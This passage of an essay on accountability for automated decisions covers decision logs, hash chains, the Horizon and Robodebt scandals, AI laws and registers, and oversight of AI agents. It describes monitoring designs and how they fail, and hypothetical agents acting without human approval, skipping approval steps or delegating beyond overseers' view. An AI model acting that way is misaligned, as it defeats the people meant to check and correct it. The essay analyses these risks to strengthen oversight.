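Few organisations will get such a fingerprint without asking for it. *From Traceability to Justifiability*, dated August 2026, graded the documentation of 47 platforms that developers use to build software or to run AI models and agents. It graded each platform twice, the second time without sight of the first grades. It found no platform that records by default a fingerprint of everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, including its model, instructions, tools and settings. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 kept fixed version numbers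 instead. The survey covered only the documentation, so a platform might record more than its grade suggests. An organisation can also always add its own fingerprint.

The paper also describes a software project whose fingerprints were all correct but whose release name was wrong for twelve releases in a row. An investigator who relied on the name would have examined the wrong software.

The version in use is harder to identify with a large language model, because an organisation can change how the system behaves without changing the model itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model, standing instructions and settings the chatbot was using, and which customers had access to it. It also needs to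 know who approved that combination and whether anyone made an emergency change.

In many organisations, these facts are scattered across developers' tools, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological log that records approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them alongside technical changes. They built a free software library to show that developers can add such a log without much extra work, which is good evidence that the idea is practical. It is less certain that the log helps investigators, because the bank example and a second one about a clinic are both invented.

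### Replaying a decision and judging it

To replay the benefits decision, an auditor gives model 4.2 the same inputs, applies the same cutoff and checks that the results are again a score of 0.78 and a notice for $900. A different result would mean that the record was incomplete or that someone had altered something.

A successful replay doesn't show whether the office should have sent the notice, because the swapped digits produce the same wrong debt every time. Solozobov observes that many logging systems capture enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate. A reviewer would want to know whether the right data was available, whether the model was fit for this purpose and whether a person should have stepped in.

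The record shows that two sources disagreed about the wage, that the office had no payslip to settle the matter, and that nobody had checked the model against real outcomes for more than a year. The design records might also show that the model does badly on people with irregular earnings. But these records can't establish whether the law allows the office to demand money on such evidence.

The evidence should also date from the time of the decision. If a payslip arrives in May, the office should leave the March record unchanged and link a new record to it. Otherwise, the office could pretend that it had checked the payslip before sending the notice, or a critic could blame it for ignoring a document it did not have.

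*From Traceability to Justifiability* argues that organisations should make a similar judgement before they put a new version into service. The paper calls the step justifiable if the evidence available at the time permitted it. A check for this can refuse the new version, which a trace cannot do. There are four conditions:

- The software in service is the software that the organisation tested.
- Its instructions, settings and other influences on its behaviour are also the ones tested.
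- The test results come from that version and not an earlier one.
- The approval covers that version, comes from someone entitled to give it, and has the right order in time relative to the evidence.

Suppose the director of the benefits office approved version 4.1 in January after good test results, and the supplier replaced it with version 4.2 in February. An auditor could trace version 4.2 to the supplier's update, the update to version 4.1, and version 4.1 to its tests and approval. Each of these links is accurate, but nobody has tested or approved version 4.2, which produced the notice. A check of the four conditions would have kept version 4.2 out of service.

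The paper also examined 30 public software projects, including 15 chosen because they used tools to certify where their software came from. Seven of the 15 published only source code, so outsiders had no finished software to compare with the certificates. Outsiders could check seven others, and five of those fully matched their declarations. Missing evidence was therefore a bigger problem than false claims. Even a perfect score would show only that someone approved the version, not that they thought about it.

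### Detecting later changes

The hashes in the last row of the decision record protect it from unnoticed edits. A hash is the same kind of fingerprint as the one for the model's files, so changing a single character of a record gives a completely different hash. Each record contains its own hash and the hash of the record before it, which links the records into a chain.

Suppose an official changes "payslip missing" to "payslip checked" in record 1,412. The record's hash no longer matches the copy in record 1,413. The official could update that copy, but this would change the hash of record 1,413, so they would also have to update record 1,414, and so on to the end of the log.

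Someone who controls the whole log could rewrite the chain with a short program. The office can guard against this by sending the latest hash to the regulator every evening. A rewritten chain will not match that hash, and the hash reveals nothing about any claimant.

A hash chain, like a cryptographic commitment, cannot show that the data was true when it was recorded. It also cannot reveal a decision that nobody recorded, such as an instruction by telephone to ignore objections from a certain employer's staff. When the hashes do not match, the auditor knows that something changed but not who changed it, and needs a backup to see the original contents.

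Intruders can also tamper with records. Solozobov reviews a secure log that Schneier and Kelsey designed in 1999. It protects the entries made before an intruder takes over, but it cannot stop the intruder from deleting records or adding false ones afterwards.

### What published code leaves out

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) published large parts of the software that chooses posts for users' timelines, and in 2025 it published a major update. This gave outsiders an unusual chance to trace a system through its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline and worked backwards through about 615,000 lines of code, following each choice to the components and data behind it. They set aside code the product no longer used and graded the rest by how much a reader could learn from it.

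Some rules are completely visible, such as the one that drops posts more than 48 hours old before ranking, but the ranking is mostly hidden. A model outside the release predicts how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it and so on. The code then combines these predictions using weights, but all 30 weights in the release are set to zero, and X keeps the real values elsewhere. Readers can therefore see which kinds of behaviour the system predicts, but not which ones raise a post's ranking.

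Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends, where running code depends on something the release does not contain. One concerns the blue checkmark, which users can buy. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those boosts, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, and nobody outside X can tell how much difference it makes.

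The audit also shows how easily an outsider can misread the code. Old code in the release refers to 36 settings that the release does not define. Bekavac and Mayer established that the current product never runs that code, but until then the settings looked like further dead ends.

They recommend that X publish the settings it actually uses, a list of the code it runs, and the instructions and test results for Grok, the language model that labels posts. This would help a good deal, though outsiders would still have to trust that the published version was the one running. They also couldn't use the release to find out why a particular user saw a particular post, because it contains no records of individual decisions.

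### Storage and privacy

Solozobov estimates that a full decision record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes and a minimal one 200 to 500 bytes. At 20 kilobytes each, full records of all 100,000 cases the benefits office screens each year would take 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The office should therefore also record the 92,000 cases that led to no notice. Without them, nobody could check whether the model treats seasonal workers differently from other people with similar earnings.

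Storage is a more serious objection for fast systems. A payment company that makes 10,000 decisions a second would produce about 17 terabytes of full records a day. Solozobov suggests keeping minimal records of routine decisions and full ones where the risk is high. This is sensible, but it requires knowing in advance which decisions are risky. If the system wrongly treats a high-risk case as routine, it will keep only a minimal record of a decision that especially needs explaining.

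Privacy is a bigger problem for the benefits office. Its records would combine people's wages, employers and debts, which a thief, an abusive former partner or another government department might want. Solozobov's schema suggests storing hashes of personal data instead of the data itself. An auditor could then confirm that the office used the same wage throughout, but couldn't read the wage and so wouldn't notice the swapped digits. A plain hash of a wage is also easy to crack by trying every likely amount.

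Encryption suits this office better. The office can encrypt each person's data with a separate key, give the key to a tribunal if there is an appeal, and destroy it when the retention period ends. The data is then unreadable, but the chain of hashes stays intact. The retention period must be long enough for people to discover errors, so privacy will sometimes conflict with the right to challenge a decision. Cobbe and colleagues add that the office should log who reads the records.

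### Watching the staff

Records of decisions also record the people who work on them. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, argue that organisations reorganise work so that they can record it, and that staff then adjust their behaviour to the records. In one of their examples, companies log employees' entry cards to enforce office attendance. Some employees began tapping in, having a coffee and leaving, so Amazon required a minimum stay of two hours.

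Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 74% said it kept records to monitor or improve performance. Fifty-eight per cent said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of that group thought the changes were good. Some said colleagues had become more careful.

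But 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent described people who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A log that accepts only additions would have preserved both changes.

The respondents came from an online recruitment service and described their own workplaces, and most had five years' experience or less. The survey is therefore good evidence that resistance happens but weak evidence of how common it is. The 23% is also a share of respondents, not employees.

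A tribunal could find it useful to know that reviewer R3 at the benefits office spent four minutes on the case. But if managers use review times to reward speed, reviewers will rush, and if they use them to reward thoroughness, reviewers may leave cases open while they do something else. Either way, the times stop being good evidence of how carefully anyone checked a notice. The office could limit this by giving individual times only to the regulator and tribunals, and showing managers the team average.

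Records also make readers less likely to notice what was left out. The office's log has no entry for a claimant who paid a false debt because the letter was frightening, or who waited an hour on the telephone and gave up. A regulator who reads only the log may conclude that a notice was correct because nobody objected. The regulator would learn more by also telephoning a random sample of the people who paid.

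### Records that the accused cannot read

The Post Office in Britain had plenty of records. From 1999 it installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, most of which were run by self-employed sub-postmasters. The system was built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally treated it as real and demanded that the sub-postmaster pay it. More than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases linked to Horizon, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted most of them.

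In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu held detailed transaction records and a log of known errors. The Post Office could ask for the transaction records, but sub-postmasters had no direct access to them. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the error log in the court case.

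The law made this worse because English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A sub-postmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault, but the prosecutor and its supplier held the best evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000, after her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon.

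In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more convictions.

Better technology would have helped only a little. A hash chain might have exposed some later changes to the accounts, but it would have preserved false figures caused by a bug along with the true ones. The sub-postmasters needed the records, the list of known faults and an expert who could interpret both.

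Partnership on AI's *Requirement 9*, written for software that assesses defendants in American criminal courts, calls for an unalterable record of the information used in each assessment. Defendants, their lawyers and judges should all be able to obtain this record, and an auditor should be able to repeat the calculation and get the same result. Commercial secrecy can prevent such scrutiny. Cobbe and colleagues describe an Australian who could not find out how a computer had calculated a rent subsidy because the software belonged to an outside company.

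The benefits office should therefore give claimants access without making them ask. A tribunal or a claimant's expert may need the full record, the model's known faults and the error rates for similar people, but most claimants need much less. If the letter demanding $900 had shown the reported wage of $1,200 beside the payroll figure of $2,100, the claimant could have immediately spotted the swapped digits that the office's software and reviewers had missed.

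## Choosing a governance model that meets the conditions

The benefits office might print both wage figures in its letters because a statute requires it, a regulator ordered it, or the office lost a court case over an unexplained debt. The claimant can spot the swapped digits in each case. These different governance models all meet the same condition, that claimants can find out how the office calculated a debt.

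The technical design can vary too. The office could take the figures from its existing database or buy new software that builds a file for each claimant, and either would work under any of those models.

People confuse conditions with models and architectures in two ways. Some treat a particular model or architecture as a requirement when another would meet the same conditions, which can waste money and rule out better ideas. Others assume that an organisation meets the conditions because it has every part of an approved model. This second error is usually more dangerous, because people are less likely to look for harm in a system that appears well governed.

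### Two models for the benefits office

Courts and a public register can together meet all three conditions. Suppose a country uses them to govern its benefits office. The register entry lists the purpose of the office's model, its data, its cutoff of 0.75 and its error rate for each group of claimants. A legal aid group reads that the model is often wrong about seasonal workers and brings a case for one of them. The court makes the office produce its decision records and justify its method. It then rules the method unlawful, stops the notices and orders refunds for everyone affected.

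Suppose the register entry contains only the system's name and a short description, and the court can cancel only the notice under appeal. Of the 2,000 people who get wrong notices each year, perhaps 100 appeal, and all win. The other 1,900 pay, and the office sends another 2,000 wrong notices the following year. The country still has a public register, a right of appeal and an independent court, but none of them can stop the office from sending wrong notices.

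Another country has no register but requires a regulator to audit the office every year. The regulator picks 200 of the 8,000 notices at random, investigates them and finds that 50 were wrong. It can then estimate that about 1,500 to 2,500 of the year's notices were wrong. It questions the managers, orders them to stop sending notices and makes the office refund the money. This model also meets the conditions, even if no claimant ever complains.

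Mandatory audits can fail as well. If the office chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may check only that the office has a log, a written policy and a named reviewer, and then report to the director. The office could pass every year even if a quarter of its notices were wrong.

Even when they work, the two models miss different things. Court review depends on someone complaining, and a case can take years. An audit needs no complaint, but a fault that starts just after one audit could produce 2,000 wrong notices before the next. A claimant whose employer swapped two digits has only a 1 in 40 chance of being in the auditor's sample, and so still needs a way to appeal.

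### Reviews that could not change the result

An Australian aged-care system shows how a governance model can have the right parts and still fail. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament who wants a law on automated decisions, describes the system from press reports in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026). A human assessor examines an older person and enters the findings into a program, which calculates how much support the person gets. Neither the assessor nor a reviewer could override the result. Someone who asked for a review might wait up to 90 days, and the reviewer could then only reassess them and enter the new information into the same program.

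Such a review can correct a mistake in the information, but if the mistake is in the program's rules, the new result will be wrong for the same reason. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that this arrangement lasted most of a year. According to Chaney, the government changed it only after complaints, an ombudsman investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and staff can now override only results that are "clearly incorrect".

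### A court and a regulator compared

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* offers a way to compare real governance models. It applies the same six questions to six arrangements and rates each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. One question concerns accountability. Another concerns corrigibility, the paper's term for an outside body's ability to correct, constrain or halt the system, which is close to constraint.

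One of the arrangements is the oversight of COMPAS, software that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it but required written warnings about its limitations and barred them from treating the score as decisive. The paper rates corrigibility as adequate because courts and states have restricted or withdrawn such tools. It rates accountability as strained because the developer keeps the method secret and nobody has to investigate errors systematically.

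By early 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. It gets a strong rating for accountability because manufacturers must submit evidence before they sell a device, and the agency collects reports of harm afterwards and can recall the device.

These ratings are one analyst's judgement, and the paper acknowledges that another analyst might disagree. They do not show that regulators are always better than courts. Much of the difference comes from who gets the information. A legislature could force the developers of sentencing software to disclose their methods, and the courts would then have much of what the FDA already receives.

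### Laws and registers in December 2026

The main legal models supply very different parts of the three conditions, and several of them have not yet taken effect.

| Model | Status | Accountability | Constraint | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law in force; these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities can question suppliers and users; affected people can ask for an explanation | Staff must be able to override or stop the system; authorities can order its withdrawal | Automatic logs, technical documents and an EU database |
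| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force for federal departments | Published impact assessments, explanations and a way to challenge decisions | A person makes the final decision in high-impact cases | Records of decisions and a right to test the supplier's software |
| Australia's current rules | In force | Courts, tribunals and an ombudsman; a named official for each use of AI | Courts can overturn unlawful decisions; the ombudsman can only recommend changes | Internal registers that cover AI only |
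| Chaney's bill in Australia | Before parliament | Explanations, rights of review and audits by the ombudsman | Human override for high-risk decisions; limits on automating discretion | Public register and risk assessments |
| Australian government's planned framework | In preparation | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Dutch city algorithm registers | In use | Information for watchdogs, but no power to demand answers | None | A description of each system, but not of individual decisions |

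The EU AI Act would treat the benefits office's software as high-risk, a category that includes systems public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The supplier must design the software to log events automatically and to let staff understand its limits, override its results and stop it. The office, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think people's safety or rights are at risk, and retain any logs it controls for at least six months.

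None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so there can be no record of compliance with them. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as employment, education and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that AI inside regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts has until 2 August 2028. The amendment also expands the enforcement role of the European Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

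The Act also has gaps that a later start date will not fix. Someone who discovers a mistake eight months after a notice may find that the office has deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer. The Act itself gives that person no right to compensation. It requires human oversight but does not set the share of errors that reviewers must catch, although evidence on human review is mixed. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

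Canada's directive avoids that last problem because its requirements depend on what a system does to people, not on whether it uses AI. A federal department must answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and then publish the result. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also keep the right to examine and test a supplier's software. Under this rule, the benefits office could not have signed a contract that kept the model's test results from its own staff.

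Enforcement is much weaker, because each department assesses its own system and, as Daly found, the directive had no sanctions in 2023.

Australian laws that authorise automation usually treat a computer's decision as that of a nominated person, such as the minister or the head of the agency, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). This gives courts someone to hold to account, but it doesn't ensure that the person knows what the software is doing. The Secretary was legally the decision-maker for the 964 unlawful cancellations described earlier.

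The government also has a mandatory AI policy, which requires departments to name an official who is accountable for each use, keep an internal register and publish a statement about how they use AI. Chaney points out that the policy leaves out most automated decision systems because they do not use AI. It would not have covered Robodebt, and it may not cover the aged-care program.

Evidence on compliance is discouraging. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. All published the general information that freedom of information law requires, but only 17% disclosed that they used automated decision-making. Information Age's *Govt agencies fall short on automation transparency* reports that four agencies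 disclosed it explicitly, nine hinted at it and ten did not mention it. An agency may have the authority without using it, so the 17% is not quite a compliance rate. But the nine agencies that only hinted at automation left readers unable to tell whether a computer had decided their case.

A more specific duty did not work much better. Departments have had to publish their AI statements since February 2025. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (ADM+S Centre, 2026) reports that, a year later, researchers found many of the statements were hard to find or contained little information. From 10 December 2026, organisations will also have to describe in their privacy policies the significant decisions that their computer programs make using personal information, according to *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* (Gliddon and Pollock,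 2026).

In 2023, Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government's public consultation received 20 short survey responses and more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026, the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* included a framework for federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General, but gave no details of who would enforce it or how.

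Chaney introduced a separate bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's parliamentary tracker page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists it as still before parliament. The page's machine-written summary describes a public register, risk assessments, human override for high-risk decisions, and review and audit functions for the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The bill would also generally stop agencies from automating decisions that require discretion, which would have been directly relevant to the 964 cancellations.

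Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill while it works on a bill of its own. Anyone comparing the two bills should check whether the ombudsman or another outside body could order an agency to stop. An audit that ends in a recommendation would leave the agency to decide whether to stop, as happened when the ombudsman investigated the cancellations.

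A public algorithm register can help people discover that a system exists, but it may not show them how the system could fail. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. One system in use, Avola, applies the written rules on welfare and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. Its entry covers its data, the laws it applies, the caseworkers' role and how to complain, and records that the city has carried out impact assessments.

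The researchers asked eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map how Avola works and who controls it. They identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongly refused benefits, declining performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. Eight people are enough to show that Avola's register entry was incomplete, but not how often these hazards cause harm.

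It is also unclear who is supposed to read such registers. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded this about the city's own register, and other critics have found registers either too vague to be useful or too technical for most citizens. de Troya and colleagues discuss proposals to write them for watchdogs instead. That makes sense, because a Dutch municipal ombudsman can require the city to cooperate with an investigation and a citizen cannot. Compiling a register may also make officials list their systems and check the risks, even if nobody outside reads it.

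### Whether oversight must be separate from the system

Some proposals go further than these laws and require a particular design. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that separating the function that judges an AI system from the system itself is a "necessary condition" for governing it adequately. Sawaf compares self-governance to a football team refereeing its own match, which would not be refereeing at all because a referee's authority cannot come from one of the teams. Courts, financial auditors, bank supervisors, drug regulators and professional licensing bodies work on the same principle.

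Sawaf then sets a pass-or-fail test for ways of governing AI. Each must cope with the full range of threats at once, from a harmful answer to one user, to deliberate misuse, to an AI agent taking serious action that no human approved. Companies' own safety measures fail the test because the companies design and can remove them. Laws fail it because regulators rely on what companies report. Regulators could instead offer companies a choice of rules designed to make honesty profitable, but a company might refuse all of them or not know what its own system was doing.

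The proposed remedy is a judgment layer, separate software between the AI system and its users. Every request would pass through it before reaching the system, and every response or action would pass through it before taking effect. A body other than the operator would oversee the layer, its rules would be public, and its decisions would be open to inspection.

Sawaf argues that a system is governable only if someone independent can judge it, and proposes a layer that evaluates everything as it happens. Sawaf's examples support only the need for independent judgment, because courts, auditors and the FDA all work at intervals. Sawaf accepts this but replies that periodic review is too slow for software that acts at machine speed.

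The benefits office sends about 32 notices each working day, and people have time to object before it collects any money, so a regulator that can freeze collection can prevent most of the harm without watching every notice. An annual audit would come far too late for an agent that makes irreversible payments within a second, but the bank could limit the size of each payment, delay it for a day or ask a second organisation to approve it. These controls are much simpler than a layer that has to judge everything the agent does.

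Sawaf is more persuasive about a system that evaluates its own output. If the model drifts, its evaluation may drift with it, so the evaluation cannot be trusted to reveal the problem. Sawaf allows for exceptions when the evaluator is trivially independent, like a thermostat measuring a room, or fails for different reasons than the model does. The benefits office's block on collecting money during an objection could be one of these exceptions, because it is a fixed rule that would keep working if the scoring model went wrong. The block protects claimants from the model's errors, but the director could still order staff to switch it off.

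An outside layer would give better protection from the director, but only if the office sent everything through it. An operator that stopped cooperating could connect its users directly to the AI system. Someone would need the legal power to detect and punish this, so the layer would still depend on ordinary enforcement.

Sawaf also holds that serious oversight has to reach the reasoning inside an AI system, but the layer sits in the communication channel, where it has access only to inputs and outputs. Sawaf leaves the technical details to a later paper and the testing to later research, and concedes that "other architectures may satisfy the same requirements".

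The pass-or-fail test is also too demanding for assessing a single system. The benefits office's regulator does not need to prepare for a disinformation campaign, because the office's scoring model cannot run one.

### Three pillars for AI agents

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes transparency, accountability and trustworthiness as foundational conditions for giving AI agents more independence. Under this framework, an agent first advises people, then shares work with them, then carries out limited tasks under review, and eventually acts more freely within set policies. It moves to the next stage only after it has proved reliable.

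The pillars have similar names to the three conditions, but their contents differ. Transparency requires records of what the agent was told to do, what it did and when a person intervened. Accountability requires journals that link each action to its inputs, policies and participants. Both mainly provide traceability. Trustworthiness is closer to constraint, because it includes approval thresholds, fallbacks and human authorisation for risky actions.

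None of the three pillars requires an outside forum, so a company could build them all and reconstruct every mistake its agent made without explaining any of them to the people affected. Cheng and colleagues present the framework as a complement to laws such as the EU AI Act, which set requirements without prescribing how to control an agent as it runs. That is reasonable, but an organisation that adopted only the framework would not meet the accountability condition.

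One example is an agent that writes customer service emails. Its policy requires the person who started the task to approve each email after the agent writes it. In the example log, a language model correctly identified from the progress records that approval was due. If it had wrongly classified the email as unwritten, the approval request might never have gone out. The approver had also requested the email, so the check could catch the agent's mistakes but was less likely to catch the approver's own.

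The company could get the same protection more simply by giving the agent permission to save drafts but not to send them. No email could then go out until a person sent it, whatever the language model output. Cheng and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, so it gives no evidence about whether their design prevents more mistakes than the simpler one.

### Whether conditions are too vague to enforce

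A critic may say that conditions which allow so many designs are too vague to enforce. A law that told the benefits office only to "be accountable" would let the office decide what that meant. European data protection law has had some of this trouble. It gives people rights over decisions that are "solely" automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Krafft, Zweig and König, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, note that an organisation may be able to escape these rules by adding a marginal human step. The law also entitles people to "meaningful" information about the logic of a decision, but gives no firm guidance on how to provide it for different kinds of system.

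Sawaf similarly complains that the loose meaning of "governance" lets companies pass off their own internal checks as governance. Chaney argues that general principles of administrative law already applied to Robodebt and failed to prevent it, and that the ombudsman's guide to automated decisions is voluntary. A prescribed model is much easier to check, because an inspector can find out in a few minutes whether a register entry exists. A small agency that wants to obey the law also knows what it has to do.

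These are good reasons to make duties specific and binding, but Robodebt is weak evidence that vague duties were the main problem. Tribunals had rejected income averaging many times, so the law was clear enough for them to apply. They lacked the power to stop the method for everyone, and requiring more documents would not have given them that power. Agencies can also comply with a detailed duty in name only, as the Australian AI statements show.

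Krafft and colleagues argue that uniform rules would be too strict for some uses and too weak for others, so they match accountability tools to the risks of each use. A shop that recommends shoes does not need the same audits as an office that demands money from people on benefits.

A law can instead be specific about results while leaving the design open. For example, it could require the benefits office to stop all notices within two working days of an order, and to prove in a yearly drill that it can. It could let the regulator pick 50 old decisions at random and make the office reconstruct each one within a week. It could also require the office to refund everyone harmed by a fault within 90 days, whether or not they had applied. The office could meet these standards with its present software, an agent or more staff, but not with a policy document alone.

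Tests like these need a regulator with skilled staff, and a poorly funded regulator may be able to enforce only a checklist. The law should also prescribe the parts that are very hard to replace, such as decision records and an outside body with the power to stop the office. Nobody can create a reliable record two years after the decision, and an office cannot be trusted to set up a body that can stop it.

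An assessor judging an existing model can begin with the last serious error, and should ask who discovered it, how long the decisions continued, who stopped them and how many people got their money back. If an office sends 8,000 notices a year and cannot name one serious error, it has probably not been looking for errors.

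## Applying the conditions to a new kind of system

A new kind of system has no past errors to examine, so an assessor has to work out in advance whether existing rules will control it. Suppose the benefits office requires a reviewer to approve every notice before it goes out. The office wrote this rule for a scoring model, which does nothing until someone acts on its score. An AI agent, however, might write to a claimant's employer before it drafts a notice. The employer may then learn that the worker claims benefits and is under investigation, and rejecting the notice cannot undo that. The office still needs as much constraint as before, but this rule no longer provides it.

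### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a mistake called the portability trap, in which designers reuse a tool built for one social setting in another, where it may mislead people, give inaccurate results or do harm. Programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this because very different problems can take the same form in software. The same algorithm can predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an applicant will be a bad employee, because each task sorts people into two groups.

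The consequences of a mistake differ, though. If software lets a weak candidate through to a job interview, the employer does a little extra work. If it wrongly rates a defendant as high risk, that person may stay in jail. A balance between the two kinds of error that suits an employer could be wrong for a court.

Selbst and colleagues add that a tool may not transfer well even between two courts that use it for the same purpose. Suppose it recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two ethnic groups, and judges in the first court always follow it. In the second court, judges follow it for one group but reject a fifth of its release recommendations for the other, so the release rates are 70% and 56%. The developer's promise of equal treatment no longer holds in the second court, even though the software is the same.

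A rule for overseeing software can fail in the same way as the fairness tools that Selbst and colleagues described, because it too leaves out most of the setting it came from. Written guidance has similar gaps. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 toolkits for AI ethics. Many called for involving a wide range of people but set technical tasks for individual developers, and few explained how to deal with power inside an organisation. Such a toolkit might help a team whose managers support it but achieve very little in a team under pressure to release a product.

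### A child-welfare tool in a new state

Eckerd, an American service provider, developed a child-welfare tool called Rapid Safety Feedback in Hillsborough County, Florida. The tool looks for patterns in the cases of children who died or suffered severe maltreatment, then looks for the same patterns in current cases. Reviewers coach the staff investigating those cases.

In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Lindert (2016) credited the process with an average improvement of 22% in important casework practices. Eckerd was by then working to introduce it in Oklahoma, Maine, Alaska, Illinois and Connecticut, and independent evaluators were still studying whether the results could be repeated elsewhere. Lindert said the process needed "the same ingredients for success" in any jurisdiction, including a narrowly defined problem and daily access to the state's child-welfare records.

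Illinois ended its programme in 2017. The director of the state's child-welfare department, B.J. Walker, said the tool was not predicting any of the bad cases, according to the Chronicle of Social Change. The developer, by then called Eckerd Connects, defended its model, saying that the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied and that more accurate data would have produced different results. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) links the closure to a different kind of problem, which is that child-welfare models often rely on information that is easy to count, some of which has no predictive value.

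If Eckerd is right, this is a clear example of the portability trap. Eckerd's list of ingredients included access to a state's records, but the tool also needed those records to be accurate. If the predictors were poor to begin with, the move to Illinois may have made little difference. A later study, *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), found that the process did not reduce repeat maltreatment, according to Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*. The tool may therefore have been weak everywhere.

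Saxena and colleagues also report that Los Angeles County and Oregon shut down predictive programmes in child welfare amid concerns about worse outcomes and racial bias. These closures are not evidence that moving a tool causes it to fail either, because a tool can have those faults where it was built.

Illinois could have protected itself without settling the cause by running the tool on 500 closed cases from its own files, including 50 in which a child later came to serious harm. If only ten of those 50 had received a high score, the state would have known before relying on the tool that it missed four out of five such cases.

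### Four assumptions behind oversight rules

Rules for overseeing automated decisions are often based on four assumptions: there is a single decision point, it has an identifiable author, the software version is stable, and there is time to intervene. The benefits office's scoring model fits these assumptions fairly well, but an AI agent may fit none of them.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with decision points. In its example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable, because the time is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people the agent has turned away are students, an outcome she would never have chosen. As with the police patrols in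 Santoro's example, no single decision would have revealed the pattern. If she approved every refusal herself, there would be little point in having the agent, and a weekly review would come after the students had missed their meetings.

When several agents work together, the result may follow a rule that no person wrote and no single agent chose. One agent divides a goal into tasks and passes them to others, which may delegate parts of those tasks further. Solozobov points out that the first agent has nominal authority but has little access to the others' reasoning, while the others lack the wider context.

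Recording the software version also helps less than it did with scoring models, which give the same score whenever they get the same inputs. An agent built on a large language model usually makes some random choices as it generates text, and a different choice at the second step can lead it to different evidence at the tenth. An auditor who reruns the right version may therefore get a different result.

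Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* considers how much time people have to intervene. An agent can merge several decision points into one continuous sequence, so the chance to change the result may have passed by the time a person sees it. Speed can also make a rule ineffective when people still make every decision. Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, still formally decided every claim, but the essay cites reports that a system let them deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The essay suggests asking which kinds of oversight would also increase if an organisation used its system a hundred times as much.

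### Kroll's reply

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the idea that some systems are too opaque to govern. Somebody always decides that a system is fit for a particular use, and an examiner can question that decision without understanding the software's calculations. The examiner can ask what the designers required of the system, who set those requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they know that the system does what they wanted. The examiner can also compare the system's inputs, outputs and effects.

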